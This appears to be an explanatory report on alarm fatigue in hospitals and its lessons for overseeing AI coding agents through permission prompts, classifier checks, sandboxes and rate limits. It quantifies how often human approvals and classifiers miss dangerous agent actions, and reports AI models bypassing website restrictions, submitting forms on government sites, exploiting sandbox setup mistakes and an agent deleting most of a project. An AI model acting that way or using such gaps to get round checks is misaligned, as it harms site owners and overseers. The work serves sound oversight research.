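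Eye tracking supports the idea that attention shifts. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, compared low and high thresholds for a warning system that was right 60% of the time. The low threshold, which produced many false alarms, made pilots look more at the instruments and less at their other tasks.

These results do not mean that a designer should always prefer misses to false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that alerts with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, and concluded that systems prone to misses appear to hurt performance. The number of errors matters as well as the ratio of false alarms to misses, and Dixon's false-alarm system gave false alarms in 80% of the trials without a failure, far more than many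 designers would accept.

### Nurses on video

Laboratory sessions are short and nobody's life depends on them. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Reviewers watched the video and judged whether each alarm had led, or should have led, to an intervention or a consultation. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% met that test in intensive care and 1.0% met it on the general ward.

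The researchers then measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door after a potentially critical alarm sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response | Ward, modelled response | Ward, time to answer half of alarms | Ward, time to answer three quarters |
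|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

The modelled response times rise steadily, but the raw times for the ward do not. Even after 80 or more useless alarms, nurses answered half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the quietest group. The delays were in the other half, where some alarms went unanswered for about an hour. This looks more like nurses choosing which alarms to answer than a general slowing, though only 58 alarms came after 80 or more useless ones.

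The study can't show that the earlier alarms caused the delay. It did not adjust for workload, the patient's age or the severity of the illness, because it had so few nurses and patients. The delay could cause more alarms, since a nurse busy with another patient might be slow to fix a loose sensor that keeps producing them. A nurse might also respond slowly because they know that a particular baby sets off the monitor by kicking. The nurses knew they were being filmed, and four said this made them respond faster.

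Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* summarises a larger study by Bonafide and colleagues, with 38 nurses, 100 patients and 551 hours of video. Nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but they responded to actionable alarms in under one minute. The hospital takes this as a sign that nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter.

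That interpretation is plausible, because nurses know their patients and responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. But the average probably comes from few alarms, because actionable alarms were rare in the earlier study. The way reviewers label alarms could also exaggerate the difference. An alarm counts as actionable if a nurse arrives at once and adjusts the oxygen, but if the nurse arrives ten minutes later and the reading has recovered, a reviewer may decide that no intervention was necessary.

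The same study found that responses became a little slower with each hour of a shift. Tiredness would explain this slowdown, but skill at predicting which alarms matter would not.

### Doctors and repeated reminders

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is a study of on-screen alerts rather than bedside sounds. It used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as notices that a patient was due for a vaccine or a cancer test. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders they received.

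Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with a drop of 30% for each additional reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received them for the same patient that year. Acceptance did not clearly vary with how many patients or visits a clinician had.

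Ancker and colleagues used these figures to compare two mechanisms: overload, in which people have too much information to sort and too little of it is useful, and desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they live with it. Desensitisation should make acceptance of a new reminder start high and then decline. This happened with only one of the six new reminders they could follow. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had often been vaccinated elsewhere.

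Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, especially among clinicians who each saw over 4,000 reminders a year and may have stopped paying attention long before those six. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

The finding about repeats also leaves cause and effect unclear. When a clinician dismisses a reminder about an overdue test, the test is still overdue, so the reminder will probably appear again at the next visit. Clinicians who dismiss many reminders would then receive more repeats, even if repetition didn't affect their decisions. The study also measured only whether clinicians accepted reminders, and many of the dismissals may have been correct.

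### Fewer alarms or better ones

There are therefore two competing explanations. One is that having many alarms wears down people's attention, so they miss or delay answering even those they would have wanted to answer. The other is that people have learned that the alarms are seldom right and give them the low priority they deserve. This learning need not be deliberate. Mosch, Sümer and colleagues (2024) found in *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* that staff in a German intensive care unit adapted to alarm patterns subconsciously.

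If the problem is attention, the remedy is fewer alarms, shorter shifts or more reviewers, but if reviewers are rationally discounting alarms, reducing the number will not help unless a larger share of the remaining alarms is correct. Rayo and Moffatt-Bruce (2015) support the second explanation in *Alarm system management*, a review of the evidence. They found that informativeness, the share of alarms that correctly signal a specific event, was the factor most often linked to response, and that the literature did not support the total number of alarms as a direct cause.

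The chemical plant experiment supports the same conclusion. Its error rates imply about 73 alarms per 100 containers for students whose alarms were correct 90% of the time, and about 42 for students whose alarms were correct 10% of the time. The students who got more alarms answered nearly all of them, while those who got fewer ignored most. But each half of the experiment lasted 13 minutes, too short to show what happens late in a twelve-hour shift.

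Some evidence suggests that attention matters too. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) put a card under each monitor in an Istanbul hospital to remind nurses how to check and adjust alarms. After 15 days, response times had fallen by 15% to 23%. Repeated alarms had also fallen slightly, but that seems unlikely to fully explain the faster responses.

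However, the trial is weak because only one unit received the cards and the units were not assigned at random. For medium-priority alarms, the comparison group's average response time and its spread were also exactly the same before and after, which would be surprising in two separate 24-hour observations.

Reviewers may respond poorly because they get too many alerts or because too many of the alerts are false. Changing a threshold rarely shows which, because a looser limit usually makes alarms both fewer and more often correct. An owner could vary the two separately. Suppose a reviewer gets 200 alerts a month, of which 20 are correct. In one month, the owner sends a random half to a second reviewer, leaving 100 alerts with about 10 correct. In another, the owner removes 100 alerts of a type that past records show to be almost always false, leaving 100 with about 20 correct. If the reviewer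 improves equally in both months, the number of alerts was the problem, but if the reviewer improves only in the second, the problem was the share that were false.

The share of alerts that reviewers accept is a bad measure for this comparison. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before it removed the irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards. Acceptance doubled from 7% to 14%, but that could happen even if the pharmacists responded to the remaining alerts exactly as before. If they accepted 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital then removed 500 that they had always dismissed, they would accept 70 of the remaining 500, or 14%.

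Asking reviewers whether they feel tired of alerts can also mislead, because those who have given up on the alerts may not feel tired. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported no fatigue because staff did not rely on the alerts in the first place.

### Testing reviewers with known cases

A direct way to test reviewers is to give them cases with known answers. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to flag the bag, and the software then reveals that the threat was artificial. The share of inserted threats that a screener overlooks is an estimate of their miss rate.

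Almost all bags without an inserted image are free of weapons, so the share of them that a screener flags is roughly the false alarm rate. Stopping a bag for another forbidden item, such as a bottle of water, is not a false alarm, so counting those stops would make the estimate too high.

An owner can do the same with alerts from an AI agent, or with commands that await a person's approval, like those 1,053 testers reviewed in one study. The owner takes past tasks that a thorough investigation has already classed as careless or careful, changes the names and dates, and mixes them into the reviewer's queue. Both kinds are necessary, because a reviewer who rejected everything would be right about every careless task.

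Known cases can also show how a reviewer has changed. The invented figures below give one reviewer's results from a first test on 100 known cases of each kind, and two possible results a year later.

| | Careless cases rejected | Careful cases rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 80 | 20 | 1.7 |
| A year later, demands more evidence | 40 | 3 | 1.6 |
| A year later, approves half of the cases unread | 40 | 10 | 1.0 |

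In both later results, the reviewer catches only half as many careless tasks as before. In the first, the reviewer can still tell careless tasks from careful ones almost as well but requires stronger evidence before rejecting a task, so the owner could explain the consequences of missing a careless one. In the second, the reviewer has become worse at telling the two apart because they no longer read every case. The same explanation might help there, but the owner should first check whether the reviewer has time to read every case.

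The test needs a fair number of cases. If a reviewer misses 10 of 50 careless tasks, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. If the reviewer misses 2 of 10, the range is about 6% to 51%. An owner with few reviewers may have to combine several months of results.

The share of careless tasks caught is the alert's hit rate multiplied by the reviewer's. The $50 alert flags 16 of 20 careless tasks, so it misses 20%. A reviewer who catches 80% of the flagged careless tasks will find about 13, which brings the combined miss rate to 36%. If the reviewer catches only 40%, they will find about six, and the combined miss rate rises to 68%.

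A hospital may have safeguards beyond the person who receives an alarm. McLoone, McNamara and Jennings (2023), in *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations*, staged alarms for dangerously low oxygen on children's wards. They identified four things that helped staff respond: a second notification, teamwork, monitors visible from outside the room, and someone already at the bedside. Timing only the assigned nurse would overstate the danger on a ward with good back-up, so the hospital should also record whether anyone else responded.

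Inserting cases can also change the miss rate being measured. If one flagged task in 100 is careless and the owner adds five known careless tasks for every 100 real ones, the careless share rises to about 6%. The experiments suggest that people respond more when alarms are more often correct, so the reviewer may miss fewer careless tasks during the test than they otherwise would. This is a good reason to keep inserting cases permanently, since the miss rate may rise once the owner stops.

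Reviewers may also learn to recognise the inserted cases. Airport screeners who repeatedly see the same pictures can get better at spotting those pictures without getting better at finding unfamiliar weapons. An owner should therefore retire each case after a few uses and add cases that show new kinds of carelessness as investigations uncover them.

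## Permission checks and sandboxes for AI agents

A coding agent works on a programmer's computer, where it edits files, runs commands and contacts other machines with the programmer's access rights. Its operator has four options. The operator can require a person's approval before each action that changes something. The agent can run in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the system. A classifier, usually a second language model, can check each action and block those that look dangerous. Or the operator can switch all the checks off.

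Most products offer more than one of these arrangements. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, and 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders. Anthropic's Claude Code has all four. It used to ask for approval by default, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November interactive sessions on every plan started in "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether to approve actions.

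Suppose a session ends without a refusal, a block or an error. What the operator can conclude depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | What happened in a quiet session | What it shows about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | The user approved every request | Very little, unless the user read the requests |
| Sandbox | Nothing crossed the boundary | Nothing, unless the log includes blocked attempts |
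| Classifier | The classifier blocked nothing | Something, depending on its error rates and on which actions it checked |
| No checks | Nobody looked | Nothing until someone reads the log |

### Asking about every action

An approval is evidence of safety only if the person would probably have refused a dangerous action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably safe, and a careful reader would have approved them too, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. But people also reject plans because they want a different design, so the gap between the two rates is only weak evidence that users read permission prompts less closely than plans.

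Planting a dangerous command is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

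These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for an approval. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and ordinary users approve 97% of all commands, nearly all of them presumably safe. The ratio is 0.864 / 0.97, or 0.89, so an approval lowers the odds of danger by only about a tenth. If 1 in 1,000 commands is dangerous, about 0.9 in 1,000 approved commands are. After 50 prompts the ratio is about 0.98, so an approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe.

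This calculation combines a figure from testing with one from production. The testers may have approved safe commands more or less often than ordinary users do, and Anthropic doesn't report the testers' approval rate. Without that rate, we also can't tell whether testers refused less later on because they had stopped reading or because they now wanted stronger grounds to refuse. Part of the drop in refusals may also come from who was still being prompted, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

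Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the comparison to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also weren't working in their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. People might read more closely when their own work is at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

The results also show that this kind of review would add little to the classifier. Testers refused 137 (15%) of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 (5%) of the 116 that it missed. Using both checks would have raised the share of these commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

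Some permission prompts don't give users enough information to judge the request, however carefully they read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, and 31 of them involved this problem. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

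The operator should also check that a person answered the permission request. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents. When a permission was set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. An operator who knew only the setting would have counted these approvals as human decisions.

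### What users do with prompts and rules

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

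About three quarters of them said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. Three of the interviewees pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment, which is reasonable as long as the environment contains the agent. An approval given inside a sandbox is therefore probably even weaker evidence than one given outside it.

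*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with three groups, totaling 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. The first group was asked to approve each action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

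| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| User's standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who decided on every action did far better here than the testers in Anthropic's study. They approved 40% of overreach and 94% of necessary actions, so an approval more than halved the odds that an action was overreach (likelihood ratio 0.43). But they saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language and seven of them about overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The two studies also asked for different judgements, because overreach need not be harmful. For example, 88% of the people who decided on every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked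 it to do.

The model in the second group referred all seven overreach actions and only three necessary ones, so 70% of that group's prompts concerned overreach, compared with 39% in the first group. There were slightly fewer refusals in the second group, although laboratory work on alarms would lead us to expect more. The prompts looked the same in every group, so participants in the second group may not have realised that theirs were more likely to concern overreach.

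Standing rules protected people least, mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the overreach they were asked about. An "allow" rule permitted only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Selection explains part of the high approval rate, since anyone who had chosen "never" for private data got no prompt about it. But even counting the actions that rules decided, 60% of overreach went ahead, compared with 40% in the first group. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone.

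When a log shows that a user's policy permitted an action, the operator should check which rule applied. "Never" and "allow" rules record a decision the user made in advance, while an "ask" rule shows only that someone clicked to approve the action.

### How the classifier works

Auto mode sends only some actions to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, because the programmer can review them later. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands (instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

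The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the output of tools, which might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks a fact it needs. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't see the query result that showed whose job it was.

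The classifier works in two stages. The first immediately answers yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons step by step before deciding. The stages are tests in series, but the second uses the same material as the first and adds only further reasoning.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The last two columns below assume that one action in 1,000 is dangerous.

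| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Blocks that are correct | Danger among passed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1% | 1 in 14,000 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 17% | 1 in 5,900 |

Of 100,000 actions, 100 would be dangerous. The first stage alone would flag 93 of them along with about 8,500 harmless actions, so about 1% of its blocks would be right. Both stages together would block 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones, so 17% of blocks would be right. (The miss rate is also 17%, by coincidence.) A pass lowers the odds that an action is dangerous about 14-fold after the first stage alone and about 6-fold after both. Adding the second stage therefore makes a block much stronger evidence of danger, but a pass somewhat weaker evidence of safety. That is sensible for a product meant to run without interruptions, but an operator who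 wants sessions without blocks to count as evidence would prefer the first stage's stricter standard.

The 17% (9 of 52 cases) is the least certain number in the table. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, so a pass would cut the odds by a factor of between 11 and about 3. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, the two stages together missed 5.7%.

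In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, it treated one user's request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic has published newer miss rates but no newer false alarm rate. In August it reported the 11% miss rate from the tester study. It also reported a trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The miss rates of 17%, 11% and 7% can't be read as a steady improvement, because each comes from a different kind of case. Without matching false alarm rates, readers also can't rule out that the classifier simply blocks more.

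The number of blocks is no better as a measure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. If Gusto's sessions are about that long, false alarms alone could account for the figure. Gusto would need to review a sample of the blocks to estimate how many were justified.

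### Outside tests and how they chose their cases

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues ran the first independent test of auto mode (*Measuring the Permission Gate*). They wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and deliberately left unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. One reason was that the classifier did not check edits inside the project folder, which made up 37% of the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, it let through 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones.

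In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code and two rivals, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. They then added to each request a sentence stating which files, jobs or services the agent was allowed to touch, and had each checker judge the recorded actions again.

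| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Approved once the scope was stated | Blocked once the scope was stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

With the original requests, a pass from Claude Code's classifier had a likelihood ratio of 0.54 / 0.63, or 0.86, so it was about as uninformative as an approval from the testers who clicked through. With the scope stated, a pass cut the odds that an action was out of scope about 12-fold. The Claude Code figures rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and when the classifier judged those same actions three times under the original requests, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

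The gap between 54% and Anthropic's 17% comes largely from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected actions that somebody in a real session had recognised as wrong. The benchmark uses an answer key to define wrong actions, and the checker often can't determine what the key contains. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions by the three agents, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool's output.

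That doesn't make the benchmark unfair to Claude Code. Anthropic says the classifier should treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. One of the company's examples is an agent that guesses which job the user wants cancelled. By that standard, the classifier should have blocked many of these actions even without knowing the missing rule.

An operator whose staff write vague requests should expect a rate closer to the benchmark's. If the requests name exactly what the agent may touch, the rate may be closer to 8%. Even that may be optimistic, because Yang and colleagues wrote their scope statements from the answer key, and real users will forget things.

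A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues sent the same requests to Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the model had declined all the second-stage requests, and Claude Code counts a missing answer as a block. False blocks in a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. The miss rate alone would have suggested that the stronger model had better judgement.

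The three agents also repeated the full tasks with the scope stated, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 total runs. This is encouraging evidence for clear instructions, but Yang and colleagues point out that these runs can't be used to measure how often the checkers miss out-of-scope actions, because there were none to catch.

### Three blocks in a row or twenty in a session

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of getting around the block. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually has to retry only once. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and goes back to asking the user. In automated runs with no user to ask, it ends the process.

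Scattered false alarms will almost never trigger this rule on ordinary work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the chance that three given actions in a row all produce false alarms is about 1 in 16 million, and reaching twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 checked actions on average. An escalation therefore usually means that either the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or the classifier keeps flagging the same harmless step while the agent tries variations of it. The blocked actions in the log should show which.

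The inference is weaker when requests are vague. At the 37% false alarm rate from the November test, three false blocks in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

The rule is less effective against an agent that keeps trying. If each dangerous attempt has a 17% chance of getting past the classifier, and the attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed 43% of the time, which is too often for an action that can't be undone. Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier is never supposed to approve, such as sending code or secrets outside.

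After an escalation, a person has to decide again. The testers' discouraging 13.6% may not apply here, because in that study people clicked through hundreds of requests, while a prompt that follows three blocks is rare and comes with an obvious reason to read it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and one Gusto engineer in Vorwerck's article checks every action by hand for such work.

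### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an enforced limit, like a hard spending cap, so a careless agent stays inside it just as a careful one does. An operator who wants to remove the sandbox because the agent has never tried to get out needs a record of blocked attempts to check whether that is true.

The record should also include what the agent did after it was blocked. A single blocked connection may be innocent, since many ordinary programs contact the internet when they start. Suppose two agents each need a software package that the sandbox blocks them from downloading. One reports the problem and stops, and the other spends an hour looking for another way out of the sandbox. Nothing crosses the boundary in either session, but the operator would be right to trust the first agent more.

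Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor of this kind for the company's own tests. When the monitor detects an aggressive attempt to probe or escape the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations. Where it had used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something outside. It did find that models had used mistakes in how staff set up the sandboxes, though without compromising any outside system, and a count of escapes would have missed this.

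Drawing a sandbox's boundary is hard because an agent's needs change with the task. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox suited the work badly. Some sandboxes stopped the agent from running tests, building the project or using the graphics processor, yet did not protect the files inside them. Among the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files or secrets outside the project. In the others, the damage stayed inside the project, so a boundary around the project folder would not have prevented it.

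When a command fails inside a sandbox, many products offer to run it again outside. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off altogether. In a similar case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off a block on deletions so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Many Claude Code users have loosened their permission prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had allowed programs such as Python that can run nearly anything, which amounts to the same thing. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which has no permission checks. These figures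 concern prompts and don't record anyone's reasons, but like the reports about sandboxes, they are consistent with the view that a limit doesn't stay in force if it interrupts ordinary work too often.

An operator's official policy of asking about everything may therefore be in effect in only some sessions. If a quarter of them ran without checks, a report that users refused no dangerous commands last month covers at most the other three quarters. Auto mode closes part of this gap by ignoring the broadest allow-rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

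Zhong and colleagues propose YoloFS, an experimental file system that lets the agent change or delete files but keeps the changes separate from the originals until the user accepts them. It requires advance permission only for access to sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes.

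YoloFS also provides more evidence than an ordinary sandbox, which prevents a harmful deletion and logs at most a failed attempt. With YoloFS, the agent completes the deletion on a copy, so the user can see everything it would have done while the original files stay intact.

### Checking nothing, and the October 2026 incidents

Without permission checks, a quiet session means only that nobody objected. If the system keeps a full log, the session can still be quite informative afterwards, because the log shows what the agent chose to do when nothing blocked it. An operator can run a classifier over the stored actions, much as Yang and colleagues resubmitted recorded actions without executing them. This review comes too late to prevent harm, so it suits work on copies and test systems.

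Runs without checks also show how much a check adds. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile text in web pages and tool results could misdirect its models. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But with permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, and at that rate 720 attempts would average fewer than one success. The perfect result is therefore mostly due to the models and is little evidence of how well the classifier works.

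In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had crossed limits on other people's systems. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a news agency report, Claude models had submitted forms they should not have and bypassed restrictions to reach certain public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the incidents happened in both tests and internal use, and that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

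The models were able to cross the restrictions on those websites, so each crossing is evidence about how they treat an obstacle. To turn the list of incidents into a rate, Anthropic would also have to count the times a model met a restriction and stopped.

Cutting off the web was a reasonable way to protect other people's sites, but it replaced a limit that the models could cross with one they can't. If the next round of evaluations produces no such incidents, that will not show that the models have become more likely to obey restrictions. To find out, testers could build imitation websites with similar restrictions inside the sandbox, where a model could cross them without harming anyone and the log would record each violation.

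## Rate limits and spending caps for AI agents

A rate limit restricts how many requests an agent may send in a given time. Like a spending cap, it does not depend on what a request contains, so it can catch a fault that no permission check covers, such as an agent repeating a harmless step over and over. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a guide for Anthropic's customers, gives the example of a coding agent that retries an unreliable test until morning.

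### How a token bucket works

Many rate limiters use the token bucket algorithm. A token here is a permit to send one request, not a unit of text that a model processes. For example, a bucket might hold at most 100 tokens and gain 500 an hour, or about one every seven seconds.

1. The bucket starts full, with 100 tokens.
2. A task sends 60 requests within a few seconds. Each uses one token, which leaves 40.
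3. The task then sends nothing for a minute, and the bucket gains about eight tokens, for a total of 48.
4. The task sends 80 requests at once. The first 48 go through. The bucket is now empty, so the limiter either rejects the other 32 or makes them wait for new tokens.

The bucket size sets the largest burst, and the refill rate sets the long-run average. If a bucket holds 100 requests and refills at 500 an hour, a loop that sends 2,000 requests an hour empties it in four minutes, and after that only one request in four gets through.

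Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the company may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second. A task that sends 30 requests in one second and then pauses for a minute could have most of them rejected, although it used only half its allowance. A rejection can therefore result from sending requests in bursts rather than sending too many.

### Requests sent and requests served

A limiter that rejects or delays requests keeps the served rate within the limit whatever the agent does. Suppose the limit is 500 requests an hour. A busy but ordinary task tries to send 520, and a runaway loop tries to send 2,000. A chart of served requests shows 500 for both. Only the number of attempted requests and the number of rejections, 20 for the task and 1,500 for the loop, distinguish them. If the limiter delays requests instead of rejecting them, the owner should record the length of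 the queue as it grows.

Retries can inflate the request count. If each of the busy task's 20 rejected requests fails five more times, the log shows 620 attempts for 520 requests. The owner can count requests and attempts separately by giving each request an identifier that its retries share.

Spending caps can distort the log even more. When a customer reaches its monthly cap, Anthropic rejects every request until the next month, including automatic retries by Anthropic's own client software. Thousands of rejections may then show only that a program kept retrying. The error code for a spending cap differs from the one for a rate limit, so the log should record the code.

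An agent may also have exceeded its limit even when the log shows no rejections. *Add rate limits to a gateway*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that the gateway's limits let requests through by default if the limiting service is unavailable. AWS warns customers not to rely on these limits alone for security. For the same reason, an owner needs a separate count of requests before treating an absence of rejections as compliance.

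### Protecting capacity and revealing abnormal behaviour

Providers set most of their rate limits to protect capacity. Anthropic says its limits are meant to manage capacity, share it fairly, and reduce misuse and unintended overspending. It assigns them by tier, according to a customer's usage history and account standing. OpenAI raises a customer's tier automatically as the customer buys more credit. Neither provider bases tiers on how many requests the customer's tasks ordinarily need.

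Anthropic's lowest standard limit for any model is 1,000 requests a minute, or 60,000 an hour. A loop that sends 2,000 requests an hour uses about 3% of that. So an owner whose agents never reach the limit has learned almost nothing about whether they work carefully. Agents may also reach it simply because the owner's business is growing.

A limit meant to reveal abnormal behaviour has to be based on normal behaviour. AWS's *Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* advises collecting two to four weeks of data first, because detectors set on too little history produce false alarms, which make people trust the detectors less.

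### Comparing three limits

In this invented example, the median ordinary task sends 40 requests an hour, 5% send more than 200, and 1% send more than 450. Runaway loops send more than 2,000 but fewer than 5,000. The owner watches 1,000 tasks, 10 of which are runaway loops, and sets limits that trigger alerts but don't block requests. The figures for ordinary tasks roughly fit a lognormal curve, which has a long right tail, and the curve gives the number of ordinary tasks above each limit.

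| Limit, requests an hour | False alarms | Loops flagged | Loops missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 406 | 10 | 0 | 2% |
| 500 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 10 | No flags |

Staying under either 50 or 500 rules out a runaway loop. But about 400 more ordinary tasks exceed the limit of 50 than the limit of 500, and those tasks lose that assurance. Staying under 5,000 leaves the chance of a loop unchanged at 1 in 100.

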